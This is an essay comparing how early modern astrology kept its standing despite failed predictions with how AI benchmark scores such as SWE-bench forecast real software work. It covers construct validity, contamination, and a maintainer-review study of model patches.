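# Failed predictions and institutional trust: the decline of astrology and the evaluation of AI systems

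## What astrologers and AI evaluators claim to predict

Astrology is the practice of predicting events on earth from the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars. Around 1500, European universities taught it, physicians timed treatments by it, and princes consulted astrologers before going to war or laying a foundation stone. By the eighteenth century, astrology had lost nearly all of these roles. Historians call this slow decline the marginalization of astrology, and Pfeffer (2023), in *Reassessing the Marginalization of Astrology in the Early Modern World*, counts it among the deepest changes from the pre-modern to the modern world.

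AI evaluation is far younger than astrology. Evaluators test a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers, and publish the score. Developers, buyers and officials infer from these scores what a model can do and how it will perform in practical use.

Astrologers and AI evaluators both use technical procedures to make predictions, and their predictions are sometimes wrong. How can a practice keep its institutional standing while its predictions fail, and what ends that standing? A practice has institutional standing when universities, professions, firms or governments accept it and use its results in decisions without requiring new proof each time.

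Bad predictions alone cannot explain why astrology lost its standing when it did. As Pfeffer points out, people have complained that astrology does not work for about as long as it has existed. Scholars had known of its misses for well over a thousand years and had gone on teaching it. Failure does seem to have turned some practitioners against forecasting, though. Carlos de Sigüenza y Góngora was professor of astrology and mathematics in Mexico City and owned the largest astrological bookshop in New Spain. In 1695 he announced that the almanac forecasts his post obliged him to compile were a waste of time, because the more effort he put into them, the more of them he got wrong.

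### Calculating the heavens and judging their effects

To a scholar of 1500, astrology was more than one thing. Claudius Ptolemy, the second-century Alexandrian astronomer, began his handbook, the *Tetrabiblos*, by separating two kinds of prediction (the wording here follows Frank Egleston Robbins's 1940 translation). The first calculates where the sun, moon and stars stand at any moment, relative to each other and to the earth. Ptolemy had covered this in a separate treatise, the *Almagest*, and thought that only the blind could dispute it. The second judges what those positions bring about on earth. He called this kind less self-sufficient and warned readers never to compare it with the sureness of the first, because it deals with material things, whose qualities are weak and hard to predict.

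Modern English distinguishes astronomy from astrology. Earlier writers mostly used both terms interchangeably for the whole science of the stars, though Rutkin, in *Is Astrology a Type of Divination?*, insists that they did not confuse the activities. The same *astrologus* computed next year's eclipse and forecast next year's drought, and knew he could be sure only of the eclipse.

Natural philosophy, the university study of nature and its causes, explained why the heavens should affect the earth. It rested on Aristotle. In this account, everything below the moon consists of earth, water, air and fire and is always changing, while the heavens consist of ether, an eternal substance whose only change is motion. Ptolemy argued that the moving ether stirs the fire and air next to it, which in turn alter the earth and water and whatever lives there. He cited familiar evidence, such as the sun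 bringing the seasons and the heat of the day, and the tides turning with the moon. He thought that rivers rose and fell with the moon too.

Ptolemy then extended the argument to people in small steps. Farmers and herdsmen, he noted, use the winds at sowing or mating to guess how a crop or a litter will turn out. He argued that someone who knew all the heavenly motions exactly, and knew what each body does (the sun heats, the moon moistens), could tell whether the air was about to turn warmer or wetter. Such a person could also read a man's temperament from the state of the air and sky at his birth, and then predict which later conditions would suit him and which would harm him. Much of this argument rests on the sun and the tides, and that part is sound. For the last step, Ptolemy offered an analogy and cited effects that earlier observers had recorded. He conceded that parentage, country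 and upbringing also shape a life, and that an astrologer who reads everything from the sky alone will run into difficulty.

Lecturers taught this physics for centuries. Burnett (2012), in *Teaching the Science of the Stars in Prague University*, edits an introductory lecture by the Prague master John of Borotin, which opens with the doctrine that the heavenly bodies cause all movement in the bodies below the moon. Borotin wrote it around 1413 and returned to the same material in a course in 1454. Historians disagree about whether the later rejection of Aristotle's account of the heavens caused astrology's decline.

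The theologian Thomas Aquinas settled how far such prediction might go, in a part of his *Summa theologiae* that dates from 1271–72. Rutkin follows the argument closely. Aquinas sorted future events by their causes:

- Some causes always produce their effect, so an astronomer can foretell an eclipse with certainty.
- Some produce it in most cases, so an astrologer can conjecture about rain or drought, much as a physician conjectures about recovery or death.
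- Free choices and chance events have no cause that leans towards one outcome, so nobody can learn them from the stars, and whoever claims to is practising divination, which is a sin.

He exempted choice because he held that intellect and will are not bodies, and that a body cannot act on something that is not a body. In his view, the stars can still incline a person one way by acting on the flesh and the senses, but reason can resist that inclination.

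Historians usually call the two sides of this boundary natural astrology, which predicts weather, harvests and disease, and judicial astrology, which predicts the lives and choices of persons or states from a chart of the heavens. Rutkin cautions that scholars apply these labels everywhere and that they do not always help. Astrologers themselves distinguished four kinds of work: yearly forecasts for a region (revolutions), birth charts (nativities), the choice of a favourable moment (elections) and answers to a client's question (interrogations). A birth chart could fall on either side of Aquinas's line, depending on whether the client asked about health or marriage.

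### One chart, from birth to judgement

To cast a nativity, an astrologer needed the time and place of birth, but the time was often unreliable. According to North in *Scholars and Power*, Charles V of France owned a manuscript with carefully drawn charts for himself and four of his children, but the recorded moment of birth was partly artificial, produced by a correction procedure called animodar.

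Once the astrologer has a time, he uses astronomical tables to find where the sun, the moon and the five visible planets stood in the zodiac, the belt of sky through which they travel, which is divided into twelve signs of thirty degrees each. He then finds which degree of the zodiac was rising over the eastern horizon at that moment, as seen from the birthplace. The first of twelve houses begins at that degree. The houses divide the sky around the birthplace, and each governs an area of life. The first governs the body and life itself, the seventh marriage, and the eighth death. The astrologer next works out the aspects, which are the angles between the planets. Astrologers treat angles of 60 and 120 degrees as friendly and angles of 90 and 180 degrees as hostile.

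Up to this point the work is geometry, and a colleague can check it. North mentions a chart for Edward IV of England that John Argentine, a Cambridge physician, drew up with tables for Norwich, although the king was born in Rouen, much further south. The mistake would have shifted the rising degree and the houses but hardly changed the planets' places in the signs. Anyone with the right tables could have caught it without waiting to see how Edward's life turned out. The geometry also doesn't depend on any view of how the planets are really arranged, because, as Pfeffer observes, the chart uses only their positions as seen from the earth.

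To judge a chart, the astrologer applies rules about planets and houses. Each sign has a ruling planet, and the ruler of the sign in which a house begins is the lord of that house. Roger Bolingbroke, an Oxford scholar whom the English crown put on trial in 1441, produced a text with such rules. Under one of them, when someone asks about a sick person, the patient will die if the lord of the first house is in the eighth. If Aries is rising, for example, Mars stands for the patient because it rules Aries, and the verdict is death if Mars is in the eighth house, the house of death. This rule was for interrogations, where the astrologer casts the chart for the moment of the question, but nativities also used houses and their lords. Many such rules applied to any one chart, and some conflicted, so the astrologer had to weigh them against each other.

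Bolingbroke studied Henry VI's astrological chart. The king appointed two Cambridge men to examine his work, and they interpreted it as a prediction of the king's death. Bolingbroke was executed for necromancy, and Henry lived another thirty years.

### Where astrologers taught, and who paid them

The fullest surviving timetable comes from Bologna, where the university's statutes of 1405 laid down a four-year course. Museo della Specola's *The curriculum of astronomical studies in the Statute of 1405* goes through it book by book. In the first two years, students learned to calculate with fractions, read Euclid and practised with planetary tables and the astrolabe. They began astrology in the third year, with Alcabitius's Arabic introduction and a collection of a hundred sayings attributed to Ptolemy. In the fourth, they read all of the *Tetrabiblos*, a section of the *Almagest* and *On Urine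 Unseen*, a treatise that taught physicians to assess a patient's urine from a horoscope when the patient lived too far away for anyone to inspect it.

The book on urine shows that the course was for medical students. They spent two years on mathematics that worked before they reached the judging of effects, and they met astrology as a continuation of it. Rutkin, in *Sapientia Astrologica*, describes the whole as a mathematical system that joined astronomy to natural philosophy. Some of the students' trust in the calculations probably carried over to the judgements, despite Ptolemy's warning.

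Printers in Bologna and Venice published many of the set books in the late fifteenth century. Museo della Specola's *The XVth century* takes this as a sign that the programme was still more or less running. There were still doubters, including some physicians. Nicolò Leoniceno, who taught medicine at Bologna in 1509–10, publicly questioned whether medical astrology had any value.

Public money paid for much of the teaching. According to the University of Bologna's *The Studium flourishes*, Bologna's professors became public employees in the fifteenth century and were paid from the Gabella, the city's income from duties. At Kraków, a private donor named Stobner founded a chair of astronomy around 1405. A chair of astrology followed, but sources conflict on the date. *The Jagiellonians and the Stars* (2007) puts it 54 years later, which would be about 1459. Konarska-Zimnicka's *Late Medieval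 Krakow Astrological Prognostics Concerning Health, Disease and Treatment Methods* (2020) names Marcin Król of Żurawica as the founder, but he died around 1453.

Each holder of the astrology chair at Kraków had to issue a forecast every year, and from 1476 the university's statutes required the same of the holder of the astronomy chair. Specialists got a long version with references to the authorities, the masters of the university got another, and the general public got the predictions without the scientific commentary. Demand was large. A calendar's print run could reach 10,000 copies, compared with about 300 for an ordinary book. The calendars gave detailed advice. Konarska-Zimnicka quotes one for 1525 in which Mikołaj of Szadek recommended eleven days in May for bloodletting, five of them as especially good, and six for cutting hair.

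Courts rarely employed anyone solely as an astrologer. Every university-trained physician knew some astrology, so every king with a physician also had an astrologer, and anyone who made a living from predictions did well to practise medicine too. North thinks historians exaggerate the influence this gave scholars, and he calls astrology a small instrument in the hands of great powers. He may be right about power, but a quarrel of 1437 in his own notes shows how much standing astrology had. A physician and a theologian disagreed over whether 2 January was a good day for bloodletting, and whether the almanac should mark it with a whole cross or half a cross. Their university appointed two arbitrators, who ruled that either would do, and nobody seems to have asked whether the crosses had anything to do with patients' recovery.

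### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, is among the best-known AI benchmarks and one of the easier ones to analyze. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the public records of GitHub, a website where programmers store shared code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a change to the code, and the maintainers merge it into the program if they approve.

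The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes from twelve popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, the small programs developers use to check their code. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

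For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood at the time, which averages some 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, or set of edits. The human solutions averaged only about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit. An automated grader then applies the patch and runs tests that the model was not shown. Some of these check whether the bug is fixed, and others, typically around fifty, check that everything that worked before still works.

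The patch must pass all of them. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid patch all count as zero. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent, or about 45 of the 2,294. Most later results refer to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks. By early 2026 the leading system had resolved 78.8 per cent of those, or 394.

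### Score, ability and forecast

People who quote a figure like 78.8 per cent may mean one of three things. The first is a score, which means that the system produced passing patches for 394 of a specific set of 500 tasks. The second is a claim about its general capability, such as "it can fix bugs in large Python projects". The third is the forecast a manager wants, that the system will deal with roughly four out of five of the bug reports engineers give it next month. The capability claim and the forecast go beyond what the score records, so each needs its own evidence.

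Ptolemy's division between calculating and judging is much the same. A second person can recompute a score, just as they can recompute a planet's position. But evaluators have an advantage, because a repaired bug is a small sample of the work they want to predict, whereas the position of Mars is not a sample of the life it supposedly foretells.

How well a benchmark samples an ability depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for some phenomenon. Grade-school word problems marked by exact match, for instance, stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stronger tests to the top thirty systems' passing patches on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark. One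 in five was wrong and had passed only because the original tests were too weak. To that extent, the score had measured success at passing those tests, which is a slightly different skill from fixing bugs. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a result outside the test. A benchmark can measure a real ability and still forecast badly if its tasks differ from the work the system will do. Of the 500 Verified tasks, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) counts 455 that OpenAI's annotators guessed would take a programmer less than an hour, and only three that they guessed would take more than four hours. A team whose typical job lasts a week learns little from a score on such tasks, even if every test in the benchmark is perfect. It would have to try the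 system on week-long jobs and compare the results with the score.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The human solutions in SWE-bench are on a public website, so a model trained on a copy of that site may have seen the answers and could score well by recalling them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing older tasks with newer ones. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87 per cent of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23 per cent of the later ones. Most of the other models also showed little difference, with GPT-4 the exception. These results apply only to the models of that year.

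An answer can also leak without any fault in the training data. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early system. In about a third of the cases, the person who reported the bug had already worked out the fix and included the complete solution in the issue text.

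## How astrology survived its failed predictions

Astrology's worst failures were easy for the public to see, unlike the faults in an AI benchmark, which take a specialist to find. Astrologers printed their forecasts in advance, often with dates, and sold them in large numbers. When a forecast failed, critics mocked it in print, sometimes for generations. Astrologers had answers to this criticism, and some were quite good.

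### The flood of February 1524

In 1499 two German mathematicians, Johannes Stöffler and Jakob Pflaum, published an almanac of nearly a thousand pages that listed the planets' daily positions up to 1531. *1524年の「大洪水」の予言*, Fujii's (藤井) study of the quarrel that followed, traces people's alarm to the almanac's forecast for February 1524. Stöffler counted twenty conjunctions that month (meetings of planets at the same place in the zodiac), sixteen of them in signs he called watery. He warned that they meant change and upheaval for everything on earth.

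Stöffler did not warn of a flood, but people soon began to fear one like Noah's. By one count that Fujii cites, 59 authors wrote at least 69 works on the subject, and these went through at least 150 editions. According to *‘The Flood’ of 1524* (2012), the debate briefly overshadowed even the events around Martin Luther.

People spent money because of the forecast. *Bad Omens* (Pfeffer, 2024), an article in History Today, describes Londoners stocking their houses and buying boats, Rome storing grain, and owners of low-lying fields around Vienna selling them at a loss. A politician in Toulouse allegedly had an ark built on a nearby mountain. On the morning of 1 February, hundreds of people waited by the Thames.

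Some places flooded, but no deluge came. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi retold the story in 1649, in a passage translated in *Gassendi's Critique of Astrology* (Garau, 2020). He wrote that the weather was so fine all month that it seemed meant to prove the astrologers wrong. He took the story from older histories and probably embellished it a little.

Astrologers had disagreed about the flood before it failed to arrive. Stöffler argued against it, according to Les Enluminures, a dealer in old manuscripts. Anyone who had agreed with him could treat the dry month as evidence that astrology worked when the sky was read correctly. Later astrologers still blamed him. Gassendi cites Gerolamo Cardano, an Italian physician and astrologer, and the German mathematician David Origanus, who both regretted that Stöffler had issued the forecast and disgraced astrology. Blaming one astrologer protected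 the reputation of astrology itself, although the blame seems to have been misplaced.

### Black Monday, 1652

On 29 March 1652 there was a solar eclipse over the British Isles. Astronomers had calculated it well ahead, and two popular English astrologers, William Lilly and Nicholas Culpeper, published pamphlets on what it would bring. *Black Monday*, in the Folger Shakespeare Library's *The Collation*, quotes both. Lilly expected "an Egyptian darkness" over London on the day of the eclipse. He also predicted disputes over fishing rights, treachery from the Dutch, beggary in Scotland, and "danger either of death, or some private misfortune" for the Pope. Culpeper forecast earthquakes, pestilence, massacres and the downfall of most of Europe's nations.

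*Black Monday* (Alice Thornton's Books, 2022) records that the darkness did fall on Scotland and much of northern England. In London the eclipse was only partial, and one observer could still read indoors. The day was clear and fair.

In *The Astrologers Bugbear*, a pamphlet of the same year, L. P. described the panic. Londoners kept their shops shut, and some stayed in bed until two in the afternoon because they were afraid to get up for dinner. A man posing as a foreign doctor sold an antidote to the eclipse. L. P. was writing to amuse, for a printer who gave his name as Sicnarf Seloc, which is Francis Coles spelled backwards. His stories of suicides and jilted brides shouldn't be used to estimate how many such cases there were, but he expected his readers to recognise the fright.

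L. P. also approved of using the stars to foretell the seasons and to choose the right time for letting blood, and he objected only to men like Lilly who went further than they should. *Black Munday turn'd white*, published anonymously about a week after the eclipse, was harsher, but it too granted that astrologers could work out when an eclipse would happen. It complained that they could not tell whether the day would be clear or cloudy. Ptolemy had made the same division between calculating the movements of the heavens and judging their effects, and the eclipse was a clear success for the calculation.

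Culpeper had prepared his defence before the day came. He wrote that "a few years will shew" whether he was right, and that anyone who criticised him sooner only showed his own folly. The prediction of darkness in London could be proved wrong on a particular morning, but the predictions of massacres and earthquakes had no deadline. Some of Lilly's forecasts came roughly true. By that summer England and the Dutch Republic were at war at sea. The two countries had been quarrelling over trade and shipping, so a well-informed Londoner could have made the same guess without an eclipse, but an admirer of Lilly would have remembered that he had predicted it in print.

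### Morin and the death of Gassendi

Jean-Baptiste Morin, professor of mathematics at the Collège royal in Paris, was astrology's most determined defender in France. Gassendi, a priest, astronomer and philosopher, was one of its most influential opponents. The two were friends until they fell out, partly over whether the earth moves. Hine's *J. B. Morin* recounts that during the quarrel Morin announced that Gassendi was in danger of dying of an illness at the end of July or the beginning of August 1650.

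Morin's forecast named Gassendi, the kind of death he would die and a period of perhaps two weeks, but Gassendi lived until 1655. Gassendi's side publicized the failure in a Latin pamphlet of 1651, whose title page advertised the false prophecy of his death, which Morin had published three times. The pamphlet appeared under the name of Gassendi's pupil François Bernier, but Garau (2024), in *Patronage, cultural politics and the marginalization of astrology in seventeenth-century France*, found evidence that Gassendi wrote it himself. According to Garau, Morin and Gassendi reconciled in 1654, when Gassendi was gravely ill.

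Morin answered that astrologers make such predictions so that people can avoid the danger by taking care. The remark comes from letters printed in 1650, so he may have written it before the end of August. If so, he had an explanation ready for either outcome, since he could take Gassendi's death as confirming the chart and his survival as showing only that the warning had been useful.

Morin was less strict about timing when a forecast went well. In 1632 Cardinal Richelieu, the French chief minister, asked him what would become of Gustavus Adolphus, the Swedish king then fighting in Germany. Morin predicted that he would die, and the king was killed at the battle of Lützen that November. Garau puts the death about two months after the date Morin had given, though Hine repeats an older estimate of several days. Morin counted the forecast among his successes. A two-month error would have been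 a clear miss by the standard of the Gassendi forecast, and the death of a king who led his own cavalry in a long war was not hard to predict.

In 1660 an anonymous English writer replied to a translation of Gassendi's attack on astrology by printing Morin's failed horoscope of Gassendi and claiming on the title page that it proved astrology true.

### The replies to failure

In 1649 Gassendi attacked astrology in about eighty pages of a commentary on the Greek philosopher Epicurus. He had studied astrology as a young man, and he set out the astrologers' replies before answering them. Garau argues that Gassendi's main objection was that astrology had no genuine experiments behind it.

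Readers of Ptolemy did not expect astrology to be right every time. Ancient writers classed it among the stochastic arts, which aim at a result and sometimes miss, and Pfeffer stresses that its practitioners therefore expected errors. The usual comparison was with medicine, since even a competent physician loses patients and nobody concludes that medicine is a fraud. On this view, astrology should be judged only by its long-run rate of success, and a single miss, even a spectacular one, counts for very little.

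Gassendi accepted the principle and asked whether astrology met it. He distinguished three degrees of knowledge about the future:

- If a cause or sign is always followed by its effect, as dawn is by sunrise, a person can have foreknowledge.
- If it appears with the effect more often than without it, a person can make a conjecture.
- If nobody has made enough observations to show even that, the forecast is mere prophecy.

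He placed medicine in the middle group because he thought its predictions mostly came true and their causes could be observed, though this overrated the medicine of 1649. He put astrology in the last group because its predictions seldom came true and, when one did, nobody could show that the heavens had caused it. The standard for his middle group is close to a modern statistical test. Meeting it requires counting both hits and misses, but the astrologers offered only examples of their hits.

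Astrologers could also blame a failed prediction on an inaccurate birth time. The sky appears to turn once in 24 hours, so a new degree of the zodiac rises about every four minutes and a new sign about every two hours. An error of half an hour moves the rising degree by seven or eight degrees. In roughly one chart in four, that changes the rising sign and therefore the ruling planet of the first house. Gassendi knew how inaccurate clocks were and used this against astrologers. He asked whether, in a thousand nativities, there was even one where an observer had stood by with an astrolabe to measure the time. Even then, the sky might be overcast or the instrument badly made. Morin could have named one such birth, because the court had him on hand when Louis XIV was born in 1638, and he took the measurements himself.

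An inaccurately recorded birth time is a sound explanation for a failed forecast. But if the record is too unreliable for a failure to count against astrology, it is also too unreliable for a success to count in its favour. An astrologer who checks the birth time only after a failed forecast therefore cannot use the results to measure astrology's accuracy.

Astrologers could also explain a failed prediction by reweighing conflicting influences. One who had forecast an injury from Mars could conclude afterwards that he had given Jupiter's protection too little weight. Gassendi asked how anyone had learned the separate effects of the planets. People can see that the sun heats, he wrote, but he asked what observation ties a given effect to Jupiter alone. The exact arrangement of the sky does not return even after a thousand centuries, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

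Morin took the objection that astrologers could not separate the planets' mixed influences seriously enough to devote a whole book of his *Astrologia Gallica*, published in 1661 after his death, to astrological experience. He replied that people often separate mixed causes. They can smell both the rose and the jasmine in a garland, and a cook can taste the individual spices in a dish. But the cook has tasted each spice alone at some point, while no astrologer has ever been able to observe the supposed effects of Mars without the other planets present.

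Gassendi noticed a case where the sun's influence could be separated from a constellation's. The ancients took the appearance of Canis Major as a sign of the hot season. Because the stars shift slowly against the calendar, the constellation appeared about a month later in Gassendi's time than in antiquity, but the heat had stayed with the sun. He remarked that in ten thousand years Canis Major would appear in January, when nobody would expect it to bring hot weather. Nobody had comparable evidence about the influence of the planets.

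As a last resort, defenders of astrology blamed the astrologer. Gassendi reports their general argument that a failed prediction was the fault of a practitioner who had not taken everything into account. Cardano and Origanus blamed Stöffler in this way, and L. P. blamed Lilly. The charge was often true, since many astrologers were incompetent. But identifying the incompetent ones by their wrong forecasts makes astrology infallible by definition. A fair test would have to name the good astrologers beforehand and then count how often they were right. Gassendi's opponents could also attribute a failure to God, since they held that the stars are subject to him and that he may avert what they portend. L. P., who despised the forecasters of 1652, thanked God for England's deliverance on Black Monday, which comes close to granting that England had been in danger.

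Astrologers also protected their forecasts in advance by wording them vaguely. Lilly's forecast for the Pope is an example, since almost everyone suffers some private misfortune in a year. He also taught ordinary readers to make forecasts that were hard to disprove. In a handbook on eclipses, he wrote that an eclipse in the first third of Leo announces the death of a famous prince, but that a prince who escapes death will still suffer many misfortunes and lose treasure.

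The most respectable defence was that the stars incline but do not compel. Under Aquinas's doctrine, a man whose chart inclined him to violence could live peacefully without disproving the chart. Morin's remark about prudence extends the idea from character to events.

This doctrine made errors useful. The Church's gravest objection to astrology was that it made human life a matter of fate, which left no room for sin or merit. An astrologer who was always right would have been in serious trouble, because his record would have suggested that people's choices were fixed at birth. Pfeffer reports that the historian Philipp Nothaft, in a study of fourteenth-century Paris, suggested that astrologers' mistakes may have helped the art in the long run by weakening the charge of determinism. His suggestion concerns astrology's standing with theologians, and it plausibly explains why they could live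 with an unreliable art, but it can't explain why a client would pay for one.

### Reform through better data

Some of astrology's ablest defenders admitted that it was in a bad state and proposed to reform it. Johannes Kepler, who discovered that the planets move in ellipses, compared its foundations to a filthy puddle that a mathematical mind would enter only if beaten. About eight hundred horoscopes in his handwriting survive, some for paying clients and some for himself and his family. *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops* (2025) argues from this that he wanted to refine astrology and did not intend to abandon it. He published *On the More Certain Foundations of Astrology* in 1601, and in a 1610 book he maintained that good forecasts required competent mathematics and adequate observation. He discarded much of the traditional system of signs and houses but kept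 the aspects and added new ones.

Ptolemy had known only Europe, Asia and North Africa, so in 1628 Morin also called for reports from people in other regions, including inside the Arctic Circle, to find out how the houses and planets worked there. Later in the century John Goad, a London headmaster, kept a weather diary for about thirty years, compared it with the aspects of the planets, and published the results in 1686 as *Astro-Meteorologica*. Of all the reformers, he chose the subject best suited to testing, because weather forecasts can be checked every day and don't depend on knowing a time of birth.

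Gassendi thought the reformers' efforts to collect better records were hopeless. He argued that if the Chaldeans, the astrologers of ancient Babylonia, had failed to establish the art after supposedly observing for centuries, a few more years would not do it. This is one of his weaker arguments, because thirty years of careful records can be worth more than many centuries of careless ones, as astronomers had recently shown with Tycho Brahe's observations. The reformers' real difficulty was that they were convinced from the start that celestial influences existed. They took each failure as a reason to keep collecting, and they had not said what result would make them stop.

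### Popper's charge and Kuhn's reply

The best-known modern criticism of how astrologers handled failed predictions comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In "Science: Conjectures and Refutations", published in 1963, he proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. He accused astrologers of making their prophecies so vague that they could explain away anything that might have refuted them, which made their theory untestable. Pfeffer notes that some people in the seventeenth century had already rejected astrology because they thought it could not be studied by experiment and so could not be a real science.

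Popper's description fits Lilly's prediction about the Pope very well, but not the prediction of a flood in February 1524 or Morin's prediction for a two-week period in the summer of 1650. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made this objection in his 1970 essay "Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?", pointing out that many astrological predictions had failed outright and that even convinced astrologers admitted it. He also thought their excuses were reasonable enough. Physicians and weather forecasters similarly blamed their own failures on the complexity of the subject and poor data.

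In Kuhn's view, astrology lacked puzzles. When a planet was not where an astronomer had predicted, he had a definite problem to work on. He could measure again or adjust one of the circles in his model, and his colleagues could check whether the change helped. When a horoscope failed, the cause might be the birth time, the weighing of the planets, the client's free will or some unknown influence, and the astrologer had no way to find out which. He had rules to apply, as a craftsman has, but he could not learn from his failures how to improve them.

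Kuhn's account fits birth charts better than Popper's does, and it agrees with Gassendi's complaint that the same arrangement of the sky never recurs. It is less convincing for weather forecasting, where Goad had something like a puzzle to solve. He could propose that a given planetary aspect brings rain, then check his diary to see whether it had. Popper still has a point about Goad, who did honest research for thirty years but never stated what result would change his mind.

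### What excuses do to the odds

Some arithmetic suggests that excuses for failed predictions did more to preserve belief in astrology than stubbornness about any single failure. Suppose a client thinks that astrologers are either right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions or just guessing, and so right 50 per cent of the time. He starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of astrology, which is natural for a man whose university teaches it.

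Each result multiplies the odds by its probability if astrology works divided by its probability if astrologers are guessing. A hit multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a miss by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the astrologer is guessing and gets five out of ten right, the odds become 9 × 1.2⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 7.3 to 1. The client has reasoned correctly and is still quite confident after watching five forecasts fail.

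A believer who keeps counting hits and misses will eventually get to the truth. Each pair of one hit and one miss multiplies his odds in favor of astrology by 0.96, so he needs about 54 pairs, or 108 predictions, to come down to even odds. An almanac-maker such as Sigüenza could reach that number fairly quickly with his own forecasts, but someone who consulted an astrologer about a marriage and a lawsuit would never have enough predictions to count.

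Suppose he excuses half the misses, blaming an uncertain birth time or an incompetent astrologer. Four predictions at chance give, on average, two hits and two misses, and he counts only one of the misses. Each hit multiplies his odds by 1.2 and the counted miss multiplies them by 0.8, for a total of 1.152, so he becomes more confident even though the predictions were no better than guesses.

| Predictions at chance | Odds if he counts every miss | Odds if he excuses half the misses |
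|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1 | about 310 to 1 |

Half is more than he needs. Excusing one miss in five is already enough to stop the odds from falling.

The client's error is to treat the predictions that remain as a fair sample. Once half the misses have been excused, an astrologer who guesses correctly half the time will be right in two out of three counted cases, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time will be right in three out of four. A client who knew how many misses he had set aside would recognise that guessing could produce a score of two in three. Each excuse may be honest, but looking for excuses only when a forecast has failed biases the count in the astrologer's favour.

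Gassendi may have met such a client in his friend Valois, who never gave up astrology. Garau points to letters from Valois, some containing horoscopes, that run from 1642 to 1654. They contradict Gassendi's biographer Joseph Bougerel, who wrote in 1737 that Gassendi had cured Valois of astrology in 1623. In Bougerel's account, Gassendi pretended to share the enthusiasm, gave Valois his own exact time of birth to work on, and let experience change his friend's mind.

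### Tests that left less room for excuses

Early in the fourteenth century, some physicians tried to test the rules directly by letting their own blood at hours that astrologers considered unfavourable. Pfeffer reports that they noticed no ill effect. Astrologers could not use several of their usual defences against this result, because the hour was known and nobody had to interpret a chart.

The test could rule out only a large effect, however. If a forbidden hour harmed one patient in ten, five men who tried it once each would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no harm. The test also had little influence, since the quarrel of 1437 over whole and half crosses in the almanac came more than a century later.

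In the late seventeenth century Caspar Neumann, a clergyman in Breslau (now Wrocław), compared the city's death registers with the heavens and found no connection between mortality and the moon. His method was far stronger than the physicians', because a register contains many deaths and the clerks who kept it had no forecast to defend. The comparison did not depend on birth times, other influences on individual patients would tend to cancel out over many cases, and no astrologer's incompetence could explain the result. Neumann also counted every death, whether or not it suited the theory, a step the client in the example leaves out.

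Pfeffer thinks astrology was too flexible for isolated investigations like these to shake it easily, though she adds that they could have mattered without convincing everyone. Neumann had tested one doctrine, the moon's power over death, which many learned physicians had already stopped using. An astrologer who made a living casting birth charts could accept every figure in Neumann's comparison and continue to practice.

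## Where AI benchmark scores stop predicting real work

Neumann checked a doctrine about the moon against deaths that clerks had recorded for other reasons. Some AI evaluators now check benchmark scores against results outside the test in a similar way. They have asked software maintainers whether they would accept a model's patches, and timed programmers working with and without AI. Models with higher scores have generally done better work, but their scores have been a poor guide to how much of a job they can do.

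### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

On a real project, a patch has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests that SWE-bench runs. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the difference between these two standards. Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without being told which patches came from people.

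The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards change over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a raw rate of 34 per cent became a score of 50. The automated grader's scores needed no correction because all the human patches pass its tests.

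After the correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. At that average gap, a model that passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100 would have a corrected acceptance rate of about 36 per cent. Without the correction, the maintainers would merge about 24 of its patches, compared with 68 of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

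The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent, which would reduce the gap to roughly 17 points, and METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would inflate the gap. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the grader had failed. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found that the grader had wrongly rejected valid work on only one task. The gap is probably real, but the standard error understates the uncertainty about its size.

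Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection also show progress that is not always visible in the acceptance rate or the test results alone. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely moved, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only because they were badly written. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, but code quality improved.

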